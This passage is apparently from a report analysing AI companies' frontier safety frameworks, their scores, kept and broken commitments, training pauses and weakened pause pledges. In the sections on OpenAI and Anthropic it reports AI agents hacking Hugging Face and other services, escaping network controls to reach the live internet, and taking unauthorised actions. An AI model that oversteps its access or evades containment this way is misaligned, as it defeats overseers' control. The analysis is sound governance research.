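SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, has done the closest reading of the policies. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks of the same twelve companies that METR compared. METR had recorded which elements each framework contained, while SaferAI graded how fully and firmly each company committed itself.

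The 65 criteria come from an earlier paper, partly by the same people, which adapted risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted subjects: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. A company gets 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may"). Two researchers assigned the initial scores and two others reviewed them all. The team published its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, with quotations, so readers can dispute them.

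Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

The scores are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The Cambridge-led reviewers gave Anthropic 82% in 2023, but they used a list of practices that AI companies had helped to write.

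Comparing the companies with one another is more revealing. A company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would get 54% overall, three times the median of 18%.

| Subject | Median | Best company | Best of every company combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
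| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The gap in governance is the hardest to excuse because closing it requires no scientific breakthrough. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees, senior risk officers and internal auditors, and some AI companies have copied them. But only G42 described a formal risk committee of managers, only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, and seven companies wrote nothing about internal audit. Better risk analysis may need a breakthrough, since even the best ideas of all twelve companies combined reach only 39% in that area.

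Some of the best promises may have been the easiest to make, because a company whose models are far from dangerous can promise strict controls without expecting to use them soon. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that the evaluation treats as leading developers. G42's third place needs particular caution because, as the evaluation discloses, SaferAI helped write its framework.

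The scores also measure whether a company has described a process, not whether the process would work. A company could score well for setting a clear capability threshold even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would stay below it. The 34% figure may therefore overstate how well the policies would manage the risks they name.

### What the policies leave out

To prove its policy adequate, a company would need to state the most risk it will accept, choose a capability threshold that signals that risk, and specify how strong its safeguards must be once a model crosses the threshold. It would also need to explain why safeguards of that strength would keep the remaining risk within the limit, and promise to stop if it could not achieve them.

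A limit on risk needs both an amount of harm and a probability. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. No company has published a limit in this form. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what chance of it would be acceptable. xAI refers to a "non-trivial" risk of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage.

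OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't include an acceptable probability, so two companies could publish it word for word while accepting very different risks. For a disaster that would kill 5,000 people, one company might accept a yearly chance of 1 in 100, which means 50 expected deaths a year. The other might accept 1 in a million, which means one expected death every 200 years.

Companies are no more exact about their safeguards. None scored above 10% for setting a measurable target, such as blocking more than 99% of attempts to get round a model's refusals. Google DeepMind came closest to explaining why its safeguards would be enough. It argued, for example, that a model able to speed up AI research needed stronger security because thieves could use it to build more powerful models. That is a reason to increase security, but it doesn't show that the level the company chose is sufficient.

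Plans for reducing risk are weakest on loss of control (AI systems acting outside human direction), with a median score of 6%. Anthropic had promised to develop "an affirmative case" that such models were safe without saying how it would make one, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was researching approaches. Nobody yet knows how to solve this problem, so the companies were being honest. But a policy that promises research should also specify what the company will do if it finishes the model first.

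Companies also make little commitment to look for new kinds of risk. Nine of the twelve scored zero on this measure, and the others scored 10% at most. Cohere left out the risk of models acting autonomously because it considered the evidence immature. Although immature evidence is a reason to delay building expensive defences, it is a poor reason not to keep checking for the risk.

Several companies judge a model partly by what their rivals have released. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much a model adds to the risk from competitors' models, and Meta's highest threshold covered models that would "uniquely enable" an attack. A company can then argue that releasing a dangerous model changes little because a similar one is already available. Even if each company in turn is right about that, the total danger could keep rising.

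### A threshold that an outsider could test

The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in a November 2025 update, found that companies' risk thresholds were often implicit, so outsiders could infer them only from what a company did, such as delaying a release or restricting access.

Google DeepMind made one of its thresholds less exact in version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025. In version 2.0, the threshold for models that speed up AI research referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company and a critic could disagree about whether a 30% increase is substantial, and "historical" could mean the last five years or the last fifty. The older wording was better, though it also left open how to measure progress.

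An outsider could test a threshold like this invented one:

> A model crosses this threshold if, during any six months in which our researchers use it, the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a published set of tests falls at least twice as fast as it did on average in 2020–2024. An outside auditor with access to our training records calculates this. If the auditor cannot rule out a doubling, we treat the threshold as crossed.

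Suppose the computing power needed for a given score halved every eight months in 2020–2024. At that rate, a score that needed 100 units of computing power at the start of the six months would need about 59 at the end. At twice that rate, it would need about 35. The auditor would look for a fall to about 35 or below, and anyone who saw the records could repeat the calculation.

The new wording has its own faults. If the company doubled its research staff, progress might speed up for reasons unrelated to the model. AI might also help researchers in ways this measure missed. But critics could point to these faults and suggest improvements, whereas nobody can show that "substantially" is wrong.

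OpenAI has published a threshold of roughly this kind. Its highest level for AI self-improvement includes a model that lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation. This threshold is much easier to test than Google DeepMind's, but it is also high, since a model that tripled the speed of research would not meet it.

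A numerical threshold is not much use unless the company also says what it will do when a model reaches it. xAI has numerical thresholds, including the limit of 1 in 20 on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions, but it does not connect them to particular safeguards. SaferAI gave xAI's plans to reduce risk only 5%, the lowest score of the twelve.

### The defence of looser policies

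The best argument for vague thresholds is that the tests are not good enough for exact ones. The hypothetical trial of sixty novices, for example, could not distinguish a useless model from a dangerous one. A company could have looked rigorous by setting its threshold at a 10-point rise in the success rate, but the trial would not have shown whether the model exceeded it. A precise number can also encourage staff to focus on staying under it and ignore dangers it doesn't measure.

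The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a problem for a company acting alone, but it is also an argument for common rules, because a threshold that applies to every developer puts none of them at a disadvantage.

Uncertainty about measurement does not justify leaving numbers out, because a company can publish a provisional figure, leave a margin for error, and say what it will do if a test is inconclusive. Google DeepMind could have kept its "2x" figure and explained its doubts. Stelling and colleagues found no clear public justification for the change, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had learned something or wanted more freedom.

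How much this vagueness matters depends on what the policies are for. Stelling and colleagues think current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn how to manage risk than to letting outsiders hold them to account. A company that is still learning needs room to revise its plans, and legislators can learn from its drafts. But a policy meant to make a law unnecessary has to let outsiders hold the company to account, and most of these policies are too vague for that.

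Frameworks have become more detailed since SaferAI scored them. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower tier of capability levels for significant but not severe risks. Meta's new framework, published the same month, sets benchmark scores for hacking ability and describes a two-step test for loss of control, but it still does not disclose a performance threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

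### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded some of these newer documents. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew about from A to F, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then converted the grades to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 2.0 for a C, and averaged them.

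| Company | Grade for framework | Overall grade | SaferAI score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | C− | D+ | 21% |
| xAI | D | F | 16% |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No framework |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No framework |
| Mistral | F | F | No framework |

The two evaluations agree on the top two companies and put xAI last among the five with frameworks. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for this domain, although the institute's own reviewers chose the grades. The institute's lowest grades are also imprecise. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI, and Alibaba Cloud each got a D− despite having published no framework, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having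 safety teams.

Reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with definitions, risk tiers and outside reviews. Many of their criticisms were about who makes decisions. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, Google DeepMind does not make clear who has the final say, and Meta gives its board no stated power over releases. Reviewers also criticised several companies for weakening their promises to pause.

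The AI Safety Index's overall grades are a poor guide to the quality of the policies, because only four of its 37 indicators concern safety frameworks. The rest include lobbying, privacy, whistleblowing and military work. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the marks for military work reflect the panel's assessment of policy changes and are not evidence that such work by itself makes a model unsafe.

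Comparisons with earlier editions need similar care. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) found that companies still lacked measurable thresholds and independent oversight. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that few of the index's grades for eight companies were above a C. By July 2026, Meta's grade had risen from D to D+, while OpenAI's had fallen from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F.

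OpenAI and xAI did not change their frameworks between the two editions, so their lower grades do not mean that their policies got worse. The institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and for the first time xAI did not answer the company survey. OpenAI's average of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, its old grade, which it would have kept if one reviewer had raised one of its marks by a full letter.

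### Do the graders' opinions matter?

Some of the graders want AI companies to face stricter rules. When the Future of Life Institute released the 2026 index, its chair, Max Tegmark, said the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Sneha Revanur, one of the seven reviewers, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Most of the others are academics, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

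The institute's opinions affect the overall grades most directly. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Neither affects the framework grades. But the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the campaigners graded more harshly than the academics.

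Bias is less of a concern with SaferAI's main findings because anyone can check them against the documents. For example, even a reader who opposes all regulation can confirm that OpenAI's framework doesn't state an acceptable probability of disaster. SaferAI's views matter more in its choice to compare AI companies with nuclear operators, which would seem unjustified to someone who thought frontier AI was no more dangerous than office software. The companies can't easily make that objection, since their own frameworks describe harms that could kill thousands of people.

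Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report provides a partial check from a broader group. More than 100 experts contributed to it, several of the companies reviewed drafts, and it makes no policy recommendations. The report is not fully independent of SaferAI, since Malcolm Murray, an author of the framework evaluation, led work on one of the report's chapters.

They judged the frameworks' effectiveness "uncertain". They called the frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies use, but found that they did not fully match international standards and rarely set numerical limits on risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. They also thought the frameworks might not be enough on their own, because their effect depends on whether companies carry them out. Outsiders had done little to assess whether they do, partly because companies had published little information.

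## Have companies done what their policies say?

Companies have visibly kept many of their safety promises, though several have published promised reports late or not at all. It is much harder to show that a written policy changed what a company did. In 2026 developers paused training and held back models, but usually after an accident or when a government was worried. Most of what outsiders know about why they did so comes from the companies themselves.

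### Sixteen companies and the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest assessment of whether companies kept their promises. It scored sixteen companies on eight commitments covering testing, security and public trust. Seven of the companies made these commitments in July 2023, shortly before Britain's first request, and said they would follow them until laws covered the same issues. Eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

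Researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two of them independently scored every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cutoff.

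| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Attack models to find their dangers | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |

The highest score was for labelling sound and images, but many companies got full marks because they don't make any. The eight that do averaged 84%. The lowest score, 17% for protecting model weights, comes from the study's summary. The study's detailed table gives an average of 23% because it shows full marks for Palantir, a data analysis company that the text lists among eleven companies that scored zero.

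As in the Cambridge-led review of 2023, a zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. The companies promised the White House to protect their model weights, but not to publish how they do so, and a detailed description could help a thief. Some signatories barely develop models and have few weights to protect. A point doesn't prove good conduct either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

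A missing safety report is much better evidence of a broken promise than a missing description of a company's security, because the companies did promise to publish reports. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point for reporting safety evaluations of their main model. The other eleven may not have broken their word, since the promise of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then available, and a signatory that never released one owed no report.

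### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known British complaint about a broken promise concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests and offered to all its free users within days. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on 9 April, in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that critics thought the missing report violated Google's promises to the American government and at the Seoul summit.

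According to TIME, Google published a model card 22 days after releasing the model, with only a brief section on safety. Detailed test results followed on 28 April. They showed that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking, but that its abilities were not yet dangerous. Google said outsiders had tested the model but did not name them.

Google first said that the release was "experimental", a limited launch to collect feedback, and that it would publish a model card when the model was ready for full production. It also said it had already run safety tests. The explanation would have been reasonable for a trial with a few thousand people, but Google had given the model to hundreds of millions.

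In the campaign group PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (29 August 2025), 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". The signatories included a former Defence Secretary and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and say when they had tested it.

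Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that AISI and other outsiders had tested the model (Nolan 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it said it had given AISI the model only after the release. AISI's tests therefore could not have influenced Google's decision to launch.

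The parliamentarians had a stronger case on openness than on timing. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for reporting on an individual model, so Google could report slowly without violating their wording. But signatories had promised to explain how outsiders were involved in assessing risks, and Google took five months to say whether AISI had tested this model.

The British government, which had helped to secure the promise, did not say whether Google had kept it. An MP or peer asked for its assessment in July. The junior technology minister Feryal Clark replied that ministers expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She welcomed a framework Google had recently published but made no finding about Gemini.

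Other developers had similar lapses that year, as Nolan and TIME reported.

| Release in 2025 | Safety report | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research, February | Published 22 days late | It had tested the tool rigorously |
| Meta's Llama 4, April | A model card with little detail | None reported |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April | None | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4, July | None by 29 August, according to TIME | None reported |

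OpenAI's answer about GPT-4.1 had some merit, because the company's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks and a report on GPT-4.1 would have revealed less about the worst risks. But when a company decides at launch whether a model is "frontier" or "experimental", outsiders can't easily tell a fair exemption from an excuse. Publishing a definition in advance would largely solve this problem. In all of these cases, companies failed to inform the public, which matters because the public has few other ways to find out how models were tested. None of the cases shows that a company released a model without testing it.

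### Anthropic's restrictions

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy required these safeguards for a model that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out. It added classifiers to block dangerous requests and tightened the protection of the model's weights.

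The written policy explains this decision well. It required Anthropic to apply the stronger safeguards if its tests could not rule out the danger, and had described those safeguards before the model existed. There had been no recent accident, and there is no public sign that a government demanded the change. Anthropic would also have wanted to avoid the lawsuits and scandal that would follow an attack, but every other developer would have had the same motive. The safeguards used extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions, but they did not visibly delay the launch. The case is therefore better evidence that a policy can make a company prepare safeguards than that it can make a company delay a release.

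Anthropic gave up more in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser. It could write working attacks without human guidance for as little as $50 a run. Restricting access gave defenders time to repair their software before criminals had a comparable tool.

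Anthropic's policy probably left it free to release the model to everyone, because the company had long treated hacking as an ability to study, without the fixed threshold it had for biological weapons. But Anthropic had other reasons for caution. The model's abilities had alarmed leaders in finance and government, and if criminals had used it against a hospital, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits and new restrictions.

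In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public after judging the release acceptable under its own rules. Within days the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. A developer that expects such an order has good reason to be careful whatever its policy says.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's decisions between August and October 2026 are better documented, because the company explained what it had paused and why. They followed a July incident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face and, according to Fortune (2026), four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then resumed the work piece by piece under tighter controls.

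On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a model at that level, even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security standards. Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking capabilities.

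This is the clearest case of OpenAI's framework affecting its work. The company's tests suggested that a model might have crossed its written threshold, and it took the kind of action the framework required. It announced the decision the day after it concluded that the model might have crossed the threshold.

OpenAI disclosed the next pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra result as reasons, and wrote that its approach now had to go beyond the existing framework.

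OpenAI said these measures brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring a model took about a fifth as much computing power as running it. But the company would have had to repair its test environments after the break-in even if it had never published a policy. OpenAI disputed that it was merely reacting, and told Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026) that it was tightening its standards as models grew more capable. Both explanations are probably true, and outsiders can't tell how long the pause would have lasted for either reason alone.

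The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September an agent meant to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its "safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the repair. The pause ended on 1 October.

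This incident allows an unusually direct check on whether OpenAI followed its own rules. In August it wrote that when its monitors detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In September the monitors detected the agent within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to a report in the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Unless the alert fell outside the August rule, OpenAI missed its deadline by about two hours.

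OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone still has to give the order. The company deserves some credit for publishing both the rule and the times, which allows anyone to compare them.

On 28 September OpenAI gave up its planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) says the company had expected to release it in October, until internal tests found problems with safety, alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and how it handled the limits of its tasks.

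These problems concerned how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved, whereas the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework concern what a model can do, so it is hard to point to a published threshold that kept the model off the market. OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that week. It was in the middle of its second pause, its leaders were about to sign the White House accord, and customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Even so, cancelling a launch is costly, and OpenAI evidently had some internal standard it was willing to enforce.

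OpenAI wrote some of its rules after making the decisions they cover. On the day it held back the model in September, it published guidelines arguing that developers should have to document the safety of frontier reinforcement learning before continuing it. OpenAI had already stopped such training twice, and the new guidelines can't explain its pause in August. By November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to staff use, and another before public release. Legislators could still borrow these rules, which came out of hard experience.

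### Did the policies cause the decisions?

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had also paused some advanced training after its agents took unauthorised actions. Anthropic moved some teams to other work and required them to meet security criteria before returning to their old roles, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had different policies but made similar decisions within weeks of similar incidents. This suggests that the incidents mattered more than the wording of either policy, although Anthropic may also have been following OpenAI's example.

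Researchers lack a good comparison group for showing that a policy caused a decision. Most of the leading Western developers have frameworks, and those without one, such as Mistral and DeepSeek, also differ in size, country and willingness to publish weights. Companies' conduct in 2026 was not purely voluntary either, since OpenAI (2026) was also working to meet the new laws in California and the European Union.

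Careful companies also tend to make promises first. In the White House study, the companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. The early group had only two months longer to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that its existing practices already fitted the commitments better. If researchers had scored both groups before anyone signed and found, for example, 60% and 36%, each group would have improved by 9 points, and the whole 24-point gap would have existed before the pledge. Nobody did that earlier scoring, and even a before-and-after comparison could not show what would have happened without the commitments, because every company in the study signed.

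The public record is also one-sided, because it comes mostly from the companies. A developer has good reason to announce a pause that makes it look responsible and little reason to disclose that its chief executive rejected a safety team's advice. Outsiders don't know, for example, how often OpenAI's leaders reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, so they can't tell whether a handful of cautious decisions means that leaders usually follow safety advice or usually reject it. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, published independent investigations of the Hugging Face break-in, but these cover only one incident.

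### How to find out

A better study would examine every major training and release decision at several companies over perhaps two years, including decisions the companies never announced. For each one, an outside investigator would record the policy in force on that date, the test results, the safety staff's recommendation and what the company did. Companies would write down beforehand which test results would delay a launch, so nobody could change the criteria afterwards. The investigator would learn most from cases where the safety staff wanted to delay a valuable product.

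This would require the inside access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators in September 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot that places assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company. They will assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring under terms that cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. If they were also allowed to review past decisions, they could count how often managers overruled the safety staff. But companies with more to hide might never agree to such a study.

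Researchers could also compare how one company handles different risks, because its managers, investors and public reputation would be the same in each case. If the company is consistently more careful about biological weapons, for which its policy sets a threshold, than about an equally serious danger without one, the threshold may be making a difference. Anthropic's treatment of Mythos is one example against this idea, since the company was very cautious about a risk for which it had no fixed threshold.

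Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in February 2025, the Seoul deadline, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs. Researchers could compare, before and after that month, how long each company took to publish a safety report once it had released a model. If the frameworks mattered, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft should have improved more than the other three. The early evidence from Meta is not encouraging, because it released Llama 4 with a thin model card two months after publishing its framework.

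A government could go further and run an experiment. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their progress six months after making a commitment. The next time companies sign a pledge, officials could require a randomly chosen half to report first, then compare how the two halves behaved. With sixteen companies whose scores varied as much as those in the White House study, the two groups would have to differ by about 21 percentage points before researchers could confidently rule out chance. Researchers could detect smaller effects by scoring every company both before and after the random selection. Adding many more companies would also help, but few train frontier models.

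## Do companies keep commitments that become costly?

Companies have kept some costly commitments and rewritten others. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each promised, on various conditions, to hold back a model that was too dangerous for their safeguards. By July 2026 all four had weakened or dropped those promises. A company can avoid breaking its policy by changing it first, so a good record of compliance can hide weakened commitments. The companies' main defence is that a developer that stops alone gives the lead to a less careful one. That is partly right, but it also supports a law that binds all developers, which several of them now want.

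### Small changes to the rules

Anthropic publishes the history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so outsiders can see how it responds when it has trouble following its own rules. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several lapses. It finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the new version of the policy extended that deadline to six months. Some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy described, and it did not know how to predict that margin with confidence.

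Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it was probably right. A rushed test can be worse than a late one, and a company trying to hide its lapses would not have published a list of them. But Anthropic itself found the lapses, judged how much risk they posed and rewrote the rules.

A change in May 2025 is harder to excuse. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under a stricter security standard, Anthropic amended a footnote about which thieves the standard did not have to stop. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, and any insider a state had compromised.

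Anthropic relaxed part of its security standard just before having to meet it, and called the change a minor revision. The old standard may have demanded more than the company could deliver, because it is very hard to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model.

### The promises to stop

The larger revisions changed when a company would hold back a model.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later position |
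|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards (2023) | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fall behind (2023) | No general promise to pause alone (February 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Put work on hold, or add further checks, if a model reaches a test threshold before safeguards are ready (2024) | A response "may involve" a hold (February 2025) |
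| Meta | Stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk (February 2025) | Weakened or dropped by July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute |

OpenAI attached four conditions to its new clause. Before adjusting its requirements, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". The announcement is useful because it would at least let outsiders know that OpenAI had used the clause, but OpenAI decides whether it has met the other conditions. If it only has to be more careful than the rival, how careful it must be depends largely on the least careful company able to build such a model. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of a change that made testing for political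 disinformation optional.

Anthropic's change attracted more attention because its original promise was clearer. The first version of its policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

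Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dated 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls it the policy's most significant update yet. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, a pause now depends on Anthropic's leaders deciding, broadly, both that the company has a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe is serious.

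Anthropic also added a promise to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to have outsiders review the report in certain circumstances. It now sets public safety goals too, although it calls them "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Outsiders therefore learn more about the company's risks than they did under the old policy, but have less assurance that it will stop if the risks become too great.

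Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by December 2026. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification did not restore the promise. Later revisions changed the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, and gave a larger oversight role to the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July, according to Anthropic.

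Meta's promise had an exception from the start, since its critical threshold did not apply if a rival's model already offered the same help.

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that all four companies had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some now made a pause depend on what their competitors do. Its reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. Readers can easily check the finding against OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents.

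These four were half of the eight companies that METR had listed in December 2025 as having conditions for halting development. The institute did not assess the other four, Microsoft, Nvidia, G42 and Magic. METR's list included OpenAI, which had added its clause about rivals eight months earlier. Checking only whether a promise exists does not show whether a company has made it easier to escape.

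People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Earlier versions of its policy warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so the company did not violate the policy's text. But many readers understood the pause as a firm promise, and Anthropic had given them reason to. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them ask why any other company should make such a promise if Anthropic can't.

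### The companies' reasons

Anthropic has explained its change in more detail than the other companies. One reason for the change is that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to help determine the level of risk. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

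The same problem was arising with automated AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its newest model had not crossed one of its thresholds for this ability, but said this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. The old policy required the company to act as if a model had crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. That was manageable when it meant adding classifiers, but would have been much harder if it meant stopping work because of an inconclusive test.

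A second reason is that one company might not be able to build the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cites research by RAND, an American think tank, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

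That explains why compliance would have been costly, but it doesn't show that the promise was a mistake. The original policy already called for a pause if a company could not build adequate safeguards. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be helping by then, but in early 2026 it concluded that they were moving slowly and that Washington was prioritizing competition and growth.

The remaining reason is competition. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the new policy, it argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards.

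The argument against pausing alone is plausible in some situations. If a rival is only a month behind, a pause delays a dangerous model by about a month, and the company that paused may lose customers, staff and influence over how others build AI. A company two years ahead could delay the model for much longer. The argument depends on how close rivals are and how careless they would be, and a company that profits from continuing isn't an impartial judge of either. It also supports an agreement among companies to pause together.

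### An illustration with two companies

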